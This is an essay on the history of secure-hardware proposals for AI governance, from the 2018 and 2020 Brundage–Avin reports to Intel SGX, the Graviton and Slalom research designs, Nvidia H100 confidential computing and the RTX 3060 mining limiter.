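*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first of these texts to suggest building security features into AI chips. The report has 26 authors and covers topics from automated fraud to drone attacks. Among the lessons that AI researchers might learn from computer security, its main text includes a single bullet point on whether AI chips could have features that prevent copying, restrict access or make audits easier. An appendix expands on this over about a page and a half. It was offered as a starting point for other researchers and contains suggestions and questions but no designs.

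The most unusual suggestion is a chip that would not let anyone copy a trained model off it without first deleting the original, so the number of copies could never grow by accident or theft. Brundage and colleagues thought this might be desirable if a model's abilities would be harmful in the wrong hands, or if its rapid spread would damage the economy or politics.

Brundage and colleagues did not explain how such a chip would work. Presumably it would keep the model's weights encrypted with a key that never left the chip, send them only to another chip of the same kind, and erase its own copy as part of the transfer. Even if that worked perfectly, it would interfere with normal practice, because developers routinely save checkpoints and a company with many customers runs the same model on many chips at once. Somebody would have to authorise those copies, and the limit would then depend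 on how strict that person was. The chip also could not recall a copy that someone had saved elsewhere before loading the model. Another part of the appendix, on models that customers use over the internet, warned that an outsider may be able to reconstruct a model by sending it enough queries, which encrypting the weights would not prevent.

The appendix covers access restrictions and audits in one sentence. A restriction at the hardware level would presumably mean that the chip checked for permission before running a program, so taking over the operating system would not be enough to bypass it. An audit would need the chip to keep some record of its work. These features clearly anticipate the functions of the operating licences and usage reports in proposals after 2023. But the appendix leaves out the hard parts of the design: who would grant permission, what the chip would record, and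 how an inspector would know that the record was complete. Gubrud and Altmann had described their glass box in much more detail five years earlier.

Brundage and colleagues also proposed a reference model for secure AI hardware, a common design that engineers could work from and chip makers might eventually adopt. The TPM specification had served this purpose for PCs.

The remaining suggestions borrow from cryptographic hardware, which already used tamper evidence and layouts so obscure that studying the chip under a microscope would be too expensive. The appendix gives three uses for these protections in AI. They could stop outsiders from learning about a model through signals the chip gives off, such as radio emissions, and stop someone who stole the hardware from copying the AI. An organisation could also build certain properties of its software permanently into a chip that would break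 down if tampered with, so that others could believe its promise to run the system safely.

Unlike the other two uses, this last one constrains the chip's owner. Protection against eavesdroppers and thieves serves the owner, as Safford had said the TPM did. The self-destroying chip is supposed to hold the owner to a promise, so it has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to it. A developer might, for example, promise never to run a model without a filter for dangerous requests, and build the filter into the circuit so that removing it would ruin the chip.

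Such a promise would cover only that chip. The developer could run the same model on an ordinary processor, so outsiders would need another way to know that this was not happening. They would also need to confirm that the circuit contained the filter. Fixing a flaw in the filter would require making new chips. The strict standard in the *flex HEGs memo* of 2024 resembles this idea, but the resemblance alone does not establish a link.

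### Why AI chips might be easier to secure than PCs

The appendix gives one general argument for starting with AI hardware. AI systems increasingly ran on processors that were partly specialised for AI, such as GPUs, or fully specialised, such as Google's TPUs. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that this could make it "much more feasible" to develop secure hardware for AI and get people to use it than to do so for computers in general.

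The history of trusted computing gives this some support. The TPM's backers had to win over the makers and buyers of ordinary PCs, who ran every kind of software and had little reason to want a chip that reported on them. A secure AI chip would have far fewer makers and buyers, and would need to run fewer kinds of programs.

This argument is about adoption, though, and does not address whether AI chips are harder to break into than other chips. It is also weaker for GPUs than for TPUs, because in 2018 people still bought large numbers of GPUs for games. Developers choose specialised chips for speed and price, so some would go back to unsecured hardware if the secure version were too expensive or restrictive.

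In another passage of the same appendix, Brundage and colleagues listed running on general-purpose hardware among the ways AI resembles cryptography. Governments had tried to control encryption software through export rules, with poor results, and the authors warned against copying that approach for AI, or at least urged great caution. The two passages can be reconciled because AI was then moving from general-purpose to specialised hardware, but the case for governing AI through its chips gets stronger only as that move continues.

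Cost was one of the authors' concerns. Secure processors tended to be significantly more expensive than ordinary ones, and as far as the authors knew, nobody had developed one specifically for AI. They wondered whether the risks from AI would be enough to persuade the industry to overhaul its hardware, and whether governments could encourage buyers to pay the difference. The appendix also mentions the possible use of secure enclaves in AI, an idea it credits to a 2017 paper by Stoica and others.

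Surveillance was also a concern, because a chip that can be audited can be spied on. Brundage and colleagues listed the potential for surveillance and the legal consequences of auditing among the competing interests that would make a safety requirement hard to enforce, along with cost and the spread of chip companies across many countries. They did not elaborate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was one of the organisations behind the 2018 report, and Peter Eckersley of EFF co-wrote it, but the hardware passage does not address Schoen's earlier objections to remote attestation.

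The most serious doubt was about the manufacturer, because whoever makes a secure chip is in the best position to weaken it. Brundage and colleagues pointed to fears, set out by the US Defense Science Board in 2017, that someone who controls a supply chain might plant flaws in hardware to spy or to sabotage equipment. Locked chips of the EPIC type would not help against a factory that alters the design. This is close to a fatal problem for an international agreement, because each side would have to trust chips made by the other side or its allies. The appendix leaves the problem open. A few pages earlier, while discussing mathematical proofs that software and hardware behave correctly, Brundage and colleagues cited "Verifiable ASICs" (2016), in which a slow but trusted chip checks the results of a fast chip from an untrusted factory. This would catch wrong answers, but not a chip that gave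 the right answers and also leaked them.

### Other hardware controls in the same report

In the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues also suggested monitoring the inputs to AI, as inspectors monitor nuclear materials and chemical plants, and gave computing hardware as the obvious example. A public or partly public database could show where the world's computing power was. They thought it would be even more valuable if governments later placed enforceable limits on how people use the hardware, but they did not mention the secure chips of the earlier passage as a way to enforce such limits.

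Shulman and Armstrong had seen hardware as the reason an AI agreement would be hard to verify. Seven years later, Brundage and colleagues saw it as the part of AI that inspectors might be able to count, though they were not sure about the idea. They asked whether monitoring was feasible at all, whether some other input would be better, whether a public ranking might encourage countries to race for the most computing power, and whether to include games consoles, which held a large share of the world's computing power but did little AI work.

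The report's chapter on drones describes a restriction already built into a product. Manufacturers and governments had used the software of consumer drones to impose no-fly zones around airports. DJI had about 70 per cent of the consumer market, and the authors thought this concentration made drone hardware easier to govern than AI software. They also suggested minimum standards for resistance to tampering. A drone that will not fly near a runway checks its location and overrides its owner's commands, much like the AI chip that would shut down outside its permitted country, though the report does not make this comparison.

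### The workshop in Oxford

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. On the first day, participants discussed threats and possible defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the workshop had explored security features for AI hardware, so the idea was under discussion a year before it appeared in print.

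The participants included Ross Anderson, the critic of trusted computing, and Stuart Armstrong, Shulman's co-author from 2011. Tim Hwang, then at Google, and Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also attended, and both later wrote about computing power as a policy tool. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Nothing on record shows who brought up secure hardware, who objected, or whether any of these four was in the room at the time, so the list of participants does not establish who influenced whom. Brundage and Avin sent a draft to everyone who had attended, and the published version includes a note that not all of them necessarily agreed with it.

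The hardware passage cites only three works: the Defense Science Board report, the paper by Stoica and others, and "Anderson, 2008", which it cites for both the existence and the cost of tamper-proof hardware. This is almost certainly Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, whose second edition came out that year. If so, the citation links the first proposal for secure AI chips to Anderson's work on protecting chips, but not to his objections to trusted computing. The passage does not cite Shulman or Branwen, or Gubrud and Altmann, whose glass box was the closest thing to the audits it recommends.

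## The hardware section of the 2020 report on verifiable claims

The 2018 appendix was mostly a list of things that a secure AI chip might do. Two years later, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin returned to hardware with a larger group and a more practical question: how could an AI developer show outsiders that it was doing what it claimed? More than 80 organisations had published AI principles by then, but Brundage, Avin and colleagues pointed out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that these were not binding and that people outside a company often could not tell whether it followed them. Airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions behind it, not because its manufacturer ran a PR campaign about safety.

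The report has 59 authors and grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Brundage and Avin led both this project and the 2018 report, and Peter Eckersley worked on both. But the hardware section does not cite the 2018 report, though an appendix on arms control cites it for other points.

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement that could be false and for which people can produce evidence. "We act in society's interests" is too vague to test. "Our translation service keeps your documents private" is better, and the report uses a similar question as an example. They borrowed a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. For the translation service, the evidence might be a signed statement of which program the server runs and that program's source code. The argument would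 be that this program never stores or forwards a document. A sceptic could then accept the signature but find a flaw in the code. They expected evidence to make a claim more or less likely, not to prove it mathematically.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended ten mechanisms for producing evidence that can be used to check claims about AI. Four concern institutions: outside audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its flaws, rewards for people who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about accidents. Three concern software: audit trails, research into how models reach their answers, and training methods that protect private data. The last three are grouped under hardware, though only secure hardware involves features of a chip. The other two are keeping records of how much compute is used and public funding of compute for academics.

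### Attestation and cloud providers

Before making recommendations, Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing methods, including remote attestation, which they described much as the designers of the TPM had. They added that a device can attest to how long a computation took as well as what software it is running. If an approved program normally takes 40 seconds and a signed report gives 47, the operator may have made the device do extra work. This test works only if the verifier knows how long the approved program should take on that machine.

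In cloud computing, customers and providers each have to trust the other. A customer who rents a large model cannot see the provider's machines, and the provider could save money by running a smaller model instead. Brundage and colleagues cited Ghodsi, Gu and Garg's *SafetyNets* (2017), a protocol that lets a customer check mathematically that an untrusted cloud ran a neural network correctly. It works only for networks that can be written as a certain kind of arithmetic circuit, and it does not cover training.

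The provider may also have reasons to check the customer. Even large AI developers rented much of their computing power, so a few cloud companies had influence over many AI projects. These companies already verified customers' identities and banned certain uses of their machines. Brundage and colleagues suggested extending these rules to cover AI misuse and creating a forum where providers could compare ways of detecting it. They offered this as an observation, not as one of the report's ten recommendations, and it required no new chip features.

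### Secure hardware for machine learning

The first hardware recommendation addressed the lack of secure enclaves on the specialised chips to which developers were moving their largest AI workloads. Enclaves were common on ordinary processors. An iPhone, for example, keeps the data for recognising its owner's face in a physically separate part of the device. Brundage and colleagues wanted comparable protection for models and training data.

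An enclave's security guarantees depend on the details of a chip's layout and of the software closest to it, so a company cannot copy an enclave unchanged from an old design to a new one. It has to invest again for each design and recover the cost from the chips it sells. In a hypothetical case, $20 million of work would cost 40 cents per chip across 50 million laptop processors but $1,000 per chip across 20,000 AI chips, and the company would have to pay again if it replaced the design two years later. This is why short product generations and small production runs were such a problem.

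Another obstacle was that many companies designing AI accelerators were small compared with Intel or Nvidia. AI chips also use their space differently from ordinary processors and may face different threats, so Brundage and colleagues thought some would need an entirely new kind of protection. They counted GPUs as ordinary hardware and cited a research design for a GPU enclave. Their argument about cost therefore applies best to chips like Google's TPUs and is weaker for Nvidia, which could spread the expense over far more chips.

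To show that enclaves were practical, the report cited a test of Myelin, a system that Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018) described in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*. (Song also attended the 2019 workshop.) Myelin lets organisations, such as hospitals with patient records, train a model together without showing each other their data. Each hospital encrypts its records and uploads them. An enclave on an Intel processor proves by remote attestation that it is running the agreed program, and only then receives the data. The enclave then trains the model, adding a controlled amount of random noise at each step so that the finished model reveals little about any one patient.

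Hynes and colleagues trained two image-recognition models on 50,000 small pictures, once on an ordinary processor and once with all of Myelin's protections.

| Model | Minutes per epoch, ordinary | Minutes per epoch, Myelin | Extra time | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Myelin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 4.9% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| VGG9 | 6.12 | 6.68 | 9.2% | 89.5% | 84.4% |

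Brundage and colleagues quoted only the ResNet-32 result, which is the more favourable of the two. The extra 0.6 minutes is a small increase, but the loss of accuracy means 92 mistakes per 1,000 pictures instead of 76, about a fifth more. The enclave probably didn't cause the extra mistakes, because when Hynes and colleagues left out the noise, Myelin's ResNet-32 scored 92.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary version. That run also took only 11.4 minutes per epoch, which is faster than the ordinary processor. Differences in software evidently affected the speed at least as much as the enclave did, so the 4.9 per cent does not isolate how much an enclave slows training.

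The more important limitation is that both sides of the comparison used a CPU, the general-purpose processor found in any computer. Hynes and colleagues acknowledged that a single CPU is less efficient than a GPU. If a GPU trained a model 20 times as fast as a CPU, a developer who moved to a CPU to get an enclave would wait about 21 times as long, almost entirely because of giving up the GPU. The Myelin test therefore supports the case for putting enclaves on AI chips, but it does not show how much they would slow training there.

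A developer could also split the work, keeping the sensitive steps in an enclave and sending the heavy computation to a fast chip that doesn't need to be trusted. Brundage and colleagues wanted the industry either to build security features into AI accelerators or to agree on good practice for arrangements like this one. They addressed the recommendation to companies and universities and did not ask governments to require anything.

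The report also acknowledged that enclaves fail. Researchers had already broken some of the assumptions behind them, and one attack had extracted secret keys from Intel's version, which Myelin used. The report argued that enclaves still force an attacker to take "relatively extreme measures" and help defenders know where to concentrate, though this is more reassuring when the attacker is a thief than when the attacker owns the machine.

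### A model that cannot leave its chip

The boldest idea in the hardware section, stated in one sentence, is that security features designed for AI, combined with some form of remote attestation, might guarantee "that a model will never leave a particular chip". Brundage and colleagues called this particularly promising and thought it could become a building block for more complex rules about privacy and security.

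The 2020 report does not describe a design for keeping a model on one chip. One possibility is a chip that decrypts the model only internally and runs firmware with no command for exporting it. The chip would attest to that firmware so that a remote party could confirm the restriction. This is stricter than the suggestion in the 2018 report, which would let a model move to another chip as long as the original was deleted. The 2020 report notes elsewhere that some language models were already too large for a single computer. For those models, the guarantee would have to cover a group of chips and the connections between them.

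An appendix on Google's Project Oak shows what a more complex rule might look like. Oak attaches a policy to a piece of data, for instance that only certain people may see it. Before an enclave passes the data to another enclave, it uses remote attestation to check that the recipient will obey the policy and make the same check before passing the data on. The policy must be one that software can test. The appendix gives a ban on commercial use as an example of a policy that may be impossible to verify formally, since a computer cannot tell why somebody wants a result.

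### Measuring compute

The second recommendation concerned how much computing power a project uses. Researchers often included such figures in their papers, but there was no standard way to calculate them, so outsiders could not compare even an honest developer's figure with anyone else's.

Part of the trouble is that operations differ in size. A chip can store a number in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and it can usually do more calculations per second with the shorter formats. Developers save time by using short formats where a rough value is good enough and long ones elsewhere, a practice called mixed precision. Suppose two laboratories use the same type of chip and report the same number of operations, but one used 16-bit numbers and the other 32-bit. If that chip handles 16-bit numbers twice as fast, the second laboratory needed its chips for twice as long.

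Reused models cause a different problem. If one laboratory uses 100 units of compute to train a model that it then publishes, and another uses 2 more to adapt it, the second laboratory could report either 2 units or 102. Reporting 2 greatly understates the compute behind the result, but reporting 102 counts work that the first laboratory has probably reported already. Either figure could be right for some purpose, but readers need to know which one they are seeing. Projects that run on several kinds of chip at once are even harder to account for.

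Better figures on compute use would mainly help researchers compare and repeat each other's work, but Brundage and colleagues thought they could also help with oversight. An auditor could compare the compute a company has with the compute it says it used on the audited project, and a gap might point to undisclosed work. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the company accounts for 450,000, the auditor can ask about the other 270,000.

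The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as repairs, idle time or another project. A dishonest company could also easily close it by hiding some of its chips or exaggerating the audited project's use to cover a secret project. The comparison is only as reliable as its two numbers, and the report gives no technical way to secure either. The authors had just noted that remote attestation can cover how long a computation took, but they did not suggest that chips should sign a record of their own use. They had in mind better accounting by the developers themselves, with auditors perhaps handling the figures too sensitive to publish.

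The report recommended only that one or more AI laboratories measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail and say whether others could adopt the method. The authors were hopeful because a growing share of computing took place in a small number of very large data centres, where a few operators could introduce a standard for much of the industry. But measurement costs money, and the authors were not sure how to tell whether it had succeeded, so they did not advocate "requiring uniformly comprehensive compute reporting".

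### Compute for academics

The third recommendation was that governments pay for much more computing power for university researchers. Brundage and colleagues wanted some of the people checking claims to have no financial interest in the answer. Many academics had moved to companies, partly because the companies had more computers.

Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it, so a tester needs fewer chips than the developer. The report acknowledged this but noted that a tester may have to run the model many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If each attempt occupies eight chips for one second, testing for this one type of failure takes about 67 chip-hours. Automated tests that use one AI system to search for faults in another can require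 much more.

Some claims can be tested only by training a model again. A university that repeated a company's training run could check whether the company had reported its compute correctly, and could also offer the public a free alternative to the commercial model. The report favoured government funding because companies' donations of computing time rise and fall with their profits. It suggested that governments could buy computing time in bulk from cloud providers or build their own data centres, but acknowledged that the money might do more good elsewhere.

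### The appendix on arms control

Most of the report is about companies and their critics, but Appendix IV covers agreements between countries, where no higher authority can punish cheating. A state that catches another breaking an arms control treaty can impose sanctions, use force or start building the weapon itself, and fear of that response often holds the treaty together. But a state that cannot tell whether its rivals are cheating may decide to cheat first, which can destroy the treaty. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed on rules for submarines, poison gas and weapons dropped from the air, but the restraint failed in wartime even though many of them had wanted it.

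Drawing on earlier work on arms control, Brundage and colleagues listed four conditions that make success more likely:

- the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear;
- people's horror at the weapon outweighs its military value;
- states can make sure that others are complying;
- the agreement needs only a few states to work.

AI does poorly on several of these. It has many harmless uses and is widely available, and the authors thought compliance would be at least as hard to verify in a military setting as in a civilian one. They concluded that a broad ban on military AI was unlikely to succeed, but that states might manage to prohibit particular uses.

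Hardware could help with the third condition. The appendix calls it "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because chips can be counted and software is easily copied. In 2024, Sastry, another of the 59 authors, joined Heim and colleagues in drawing the same contrast. Brundage and colleagues also pointed out that each chip can do only a known number of operations per second. A site with 1,000 chips, each capable of 100 trillion operations per second, cannot have done more than about 2.6 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. An inspector who has counted the chips can work this out without seeing the site's software.

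The ceiling shows only what a site could have done. The tools named in the appendix, export controls and on-site inspections, also treat chips as objects to count rather than as sources of evidence. Brundage and colleagues did not connect the appendix to the secure hardware or compute measurement in the main text. They said it was unclear what hardware-based verification would look like, warned of major practical difficulties, and described the discussion as exploratory. Their examples included a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons and limits on the weapons' range or payload, neither of which involves a feature inside an AI chip.

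### Evidence without enforcement

None of the ten recommendations would let anyone disable a chip remotely, slow it down, or require a licence for it to run. The hardware section mentions using hardware to "enforce and verify policies", but those policies concern the security of the hardware itself. The report is narrower in this respect than its 2018 predecessor, which raised the possibility of chips that restrict access. Tracing operating licences back to the 2020 report relies on a general resemblance, since both involve secure AI chips.

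Most of the mechanisms were meant for developers who want others to believe their claims, and a developer with something to hide could decline to use them. Brundage and colleagues still expected some pressure to build up, because customers and governments can start to insist on verification once a claim can be checked. They also concluded that regulation would be needed to make developers provide evidence for important claims and to limit the use of AI where there are not enough safeguards, but they did not propose using chips to enforce it.

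The report acknowledges that verification can achieve little alone. Narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones, but the public usually cares about the broad ones. For example, an enclave can help show that a translation service kept a document private, but no chip can show that the service is good for society. People may also not check a claim even when they can, just as many who say they value privacy still choose the more convenient product. And proving a claim false may change nothing if the people harmed cannot make the developer stop.

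OpenAI, where Brundage then worked, had promised more research. When it announced the report, it said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms, but did not say which. Twelve of the report's authors published a shorter version in *Science* in December 2021. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) kept all seven institutional and software mechanisms but omitted the three hardware mechanisms. It still discussed ways to train a model without either side seeing the other's data, but these relied on encryption rather than enclaves.

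The article gives no reason for the omission. It is only a few pages long and concentrates on systems that are in use or nearly ready, which may explain why it left out a proposal for chips that did not yet exist.

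## Secure processors and restricted GPUs, 2015–2022

Nvidia announced a secure AI chip, the H100, three months after the *Science* article, which had left out such chips. Nvidia said the H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing and presented it as a way for customers to protect their data and models. By the end of 2022, a GPU maker had also limited the speed of its products for one particular use, and Intel had designed processors with features that stayed off until the buyer paid. The motives for most of this work were commercial.

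### A protected area inside the processor

Intel began shipping Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in its processors in 2015. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program. In a cloud data centre, the hypervisor, which divides one machine among several customers, can do the same. Costan and Devadas write in *Intel SGX Explained* that SGX is meant to protect a computation even when all of this privileged software may be malicious.

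The processor sets aside part of the computer's memory for enclaves and blocks software outside an enclave from reading it. When an enclave's data leaves the processor for the memory chips, the processor encrypts it and adds a code that reveals whether anyone has changed the data or replaced it with an older copy. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013) explained in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* that an enclave can also store a secret on disk in a form that only the same enclave software can unlock.

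SGX also supports remote attestation, but its report covers much less than a TPM's. If a PC loads 300 pieces of software, a verifier relying on the TPM has to recognise 300 hashes. With SGX, the verifier needs only the hash of the enclave's initial code and data, because SGX is designed on the assumption that everything else on the machine may be hostile. The customer confirms the processor's signature through an Intel service, then sends the data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

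*Intel Software Guard Extensions (Intel SGX)*, a talk from Intel Labs (McKeen, 2015), opened with the disclaimer that "no computer system can be absolutely secure". Researchers later defeated SGX's protections several times.

### The GPU outside the enclave

SGX had a more basic problem for AI, because the enclave ended at the edge of the main processor and the heavy calculation happens on a separate chip, the GPU. Data sent to the GPU lost the enclave's protection. The driver, a program that runs alongside the operating system, controlled which parts of the GPU's memory each customer could use, so anyone with control of the driver could read a customer's data there.

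Keeping the whole calculation in the enclave was safe but very slow. SGX processors at the time reserved only 128 megabytes for enclaves, while VGG16, a common image-recognition network, took up about 500 megabytes, so the processor had to keep moving encrypted pieces of the network in and out. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reported that an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as an SGX enclave.

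### Graviton: extending the enclave

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changing the GPU so that the driver could no longer place a customer's data in memory itself. The driver would instead send a proposed location to the GPU's command processor, the component that receives instructions from the rest of the computer. The command processor would keep a private list of who owned each small block of memory. It would reject any attempt to give one customer's block to another, and it would wipe a block before anyone else could use it. For a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, the list would take up about 12 megabytes.

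The customer's program would run in an enclave on the main processor and share a secret key with the GPU's command processor. All data and instructions sent between the two chips would be encrypted. Each instruction would also carry a sequence number, so the GPU could detect if the operator dropped, repeated or reordered any.

The GPU would prove that it was a real Graviton chip by using a permanent secret key to certify a new signing key each time it started. Volos and colleagues compared this arrangement to the TPM's.

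"Graviton: Trusted Execution Environments on GPUs" (2018) assumes an attacker who controls all the software on the server and has physical access to the hardware, but cannot get inside the sealed packages that hold the processor and the GPU. The GPU's memory is inside its package, so the design does not encrypt it. Encryption would also greatly reduce the memory speed that makes a GPU useful. The design does not protect against attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar clues, and the operator can still shut down a customer's work.

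Nobody had made such a chip, so the team imitated its new functions in software on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. They trained two small neural networks and ran a financial calculation.

| Task | Extra cost of Graviton |
|---|---|
| Recognising small pictures (Cifar-10) | 17% |
| Financial option pricing (BlackScholes) | 26% |
| Compressing handwritten digits (MNIST) | 33% |

The 17 per cent figure depends on an estimate of how much time a dedicated decryption circuit would save. Without that saving, training on the small images took 53 per cent longer. The test used a single GPU and did not run the customer's program inside SGX, as the full design would require. Volos and colleagues left groups of GPUs to later work, although large AI models already needed them.

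### Slalom: checking a GPU that nobody trusts

Tramèr and Boneh left the GPU unmodified and assumed it might return false results. In their system, Slalom, an enclave sends the GPU the slow part of the computation and then checks the results.

This is practical because most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. The steps in between made up only about 1.5 per cent of the computation in VGG16, so the enclave could do those itself. Slalom checks the multiplications using a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

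Suppose the enclave needs the product of two matrices. *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The GPU returns a matrix *C* with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. The enclave can detect this error without multiplying *A* by *B*.

1. It picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and keeps them secret from the GPU.
2. It multiplies *B* by them: 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28, and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38.
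3. It multiplies *A* by those results: 1 × 28 + 2 × 38 = 104, and 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 = 236.
4. It multiplies the GPU's answer *C* by the original random numbers: 19 × 2 + 22 × 3 = 104, and 43 × 2 + 51 × 3 = 239.

If *C* were correct, steps 3 and 4 would give the same pair of numbers. Since 236 and 239 differ, the enclave rejects the answer.

The check would have missed this error if the second random number had been 0. With numbers drawn from 0 to 9, that happens one time in ten, and Freivalds proved that no wrong answer is more likely than that to pass. Slalom draws from about a million values and checks each multiplication twice. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the chance that a wrong result from the GPU passes at less than 1 in 22 billion.

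For 2×2 matrices, checking the product takes more work than computing it, with 12 multiplications instead of 8. But for matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes 3*n*² multiplications, while the ordinary method takes *n*³. With 1,000 rows, the check takes 3 million multiplications and the ordinary method takes a billion. The measured savings were smaller. For matrices with up to 2,048 rows, checking the product inside the enclave was four to eight times as fast as computing it there.

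Slalom can also hide a customer's data from the GPU. For example, a layer might triple its input, and the secret input might be 5. The enclave picks a random number in advance, such as 40, and triples it to get 120. It then sends the GPU 5 + 40 = 45. The GPU returns 135, and the enclave subtracts 120 to get the right answer, 15, without revealing the 5 to the GPU.

Slalom ran several image-recognition networks 6 to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone, or 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the data. It was still much slower than an unprotected GPU, but far faster than purely mathematical proofs. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that SafetyNets, the proof protocol cited in the 2020 report on verifiable claims, ran at most at 1/200 of the enclave's speed.

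Slalom covered the use of a finished model and left training as an open problem. During training, the weights change after every batch of data, so the enclave cannot prepare its secret numbers once and reuse them. The check also needs whole numbers of limited size, and rounding does more harm in training, where the weights vary widely. For oversight, the check is also limited because it verifies the results of the computations sent to the GPU but does not detect other work the GPU did in between.

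In the Slalom paper, Tramèr and Boneh wrote that "Verifiable ASICs" (2016) had inspired their approach and that Stoica and others had posed their research question in 2017. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI cited both earlier works. Policy writers and engineers were therefore reading some of the same papers, though this does not show that either group influenced the other.

### Confidential computing on the H100

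Smith (2022) reported NVIDIA's new H100 chip on 22 March 2022 in *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*. The chip's confidential mode works with newer AMD and Intel processors. These processors protect a customer's whole virtual machine (the share of the server that the customer rents), whereas SGX had protected a single program.

The operator switches the mode on and restarts the GPU. The GPU wipes its memory and turns on a hardware firewall that blocks the rest of the server. A driver inside the customer's virtual machine then opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests an attestation report. If the report is valid, the customer's programs can run. The GPU wipes its memory again when the customer leaves.

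The encryption covers the data, programs and commands that travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. It does not cover the GPU's own memory, which Nvidia considers safe from "everyday physical attack tools" because it sits in the same package as the chip. Calculations therefore run at full speed, and only moving data in and out is slower. At the launch, an Nvidia director told the press that the GPU would encrypt transfers at the full speed of the connection, according to ZDNet's *Nvidia unwraps Ampere successor Hopper and 80 billion transistor H100 GPU*. Nvidia later measured about 4 gigabytes a second, because the main processor could not encrypt any faster. Filling the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory at that rate takes 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters in a run that lasts weeks, but the transfer rate would slow a program that constantly exchanges data with the GPU.

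The report lets the customer check that Nvidia made the chip and has not withdrawn the chip's certificate, and that the firmware and settings match approved values.

The H100's design has a lot in common with Graviton's, but Nvidia's engineers started from a feature their GPUs already had, a protected area of memory that stopped people from copying films during playback. They asked whether something like it could protect a customer's calculations. Microsoft tested a partial version on the previous generation of chips. Nvidia may well have known about Graviton, since Volos and Vaswani worked at Microsoft Research, but that connection doesn't show that Nvidia took the design from them. The 2020 report called for enclaves on AI accelerators two years before Nvidia announced one, but this doesn't show that the report influenced Nvidia either.

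### From one GPU to eight

Nvidia offered the mode as an early trial in 2023 and released it generally with version 12.4 of its CUDA software. By the end of April 2024, NAND Research (2024) was describing it to business buyers. The general release supported only one GPU per virtual machine, and the customer had to restart the machine after encrypting a certain amount of data.

A later version protects eight H100 or H200 GPUs together with the four switches that connect them, and the attestation covers the switches too. To make this fast enough, Nvidia dropped the encryption on the direct links between the GPUs, so those links depend on the physical security of the server. In 2025, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* listed the single-GPU mode as generally available on the B200, from the generation after the H100, and also listed the H20 and H800, which Nvidia had designed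 for the Chinese market under US export rules. The chips of most interest to export officials therefore contain the hardware for signed reports, even if their owners never turn it on.

### The customer and the owner

Confidential computing protects a customer renting a GPU against the company that owns it, whereas an inspector of AI training wants to check the owner. The same hardware can serve both purposes, but the inspector lacks three advantages that the customer has.

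The customer can keep its data and take its business elsewhere if the attestation report does not arrive or looks wrong. An owner who trains a model on its own chips already has the data and can leave the confidential mode off.

The customer chose the program and so knows what is running. An inspector does not, and the confidential mode would hide the work from the inspector as effectively as from the operator, unless the owner had agreed to run a program that the inspector could check. The confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters because they might leak a customer's secrets, but an inspector might want their measurements of how the chip is being used.

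A cloud company has little to gain from breaking into its own chips, because it would risk its whole business for one customer's data. A dishonest employee would have limited time and equipment. A chip owner hiding a training run, by contrast, has a much stronger motive and unlimited physical access. Protecting chips against attacks with everyday tools is therefore a reasonable standard for the cloud, but it falls well short of what an inspector would need.

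### A GPU that slowed down for miners

In February 2021 Nvidia restricted what owners could do with one of its gaming GPUs, the RTX 3060, by halving the speed at which it could mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for computing hashes repeatedly. Gaming GPUs were already in short supply, and many people were buying them for mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* put the latest generation's improvement in mining speed at about 70 per cent, which made the shortage worse for gamers.

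Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the new RTX 3060 would look for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50 per cent, while games would run as before. Nvidia later sold cards with this limit under the label Lite Hash Rate. The limit only needed to make mining less profitable, not impossible. For example, a $600 card that earned $4 a day would pay for itself in 150 days at full speed and 300 days at half speed.

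Wuebbling said the aim was to get the cards to gamers. Nvidia had another reason to separate gamers from miners, since it launched a line of processors for miners at the same time.

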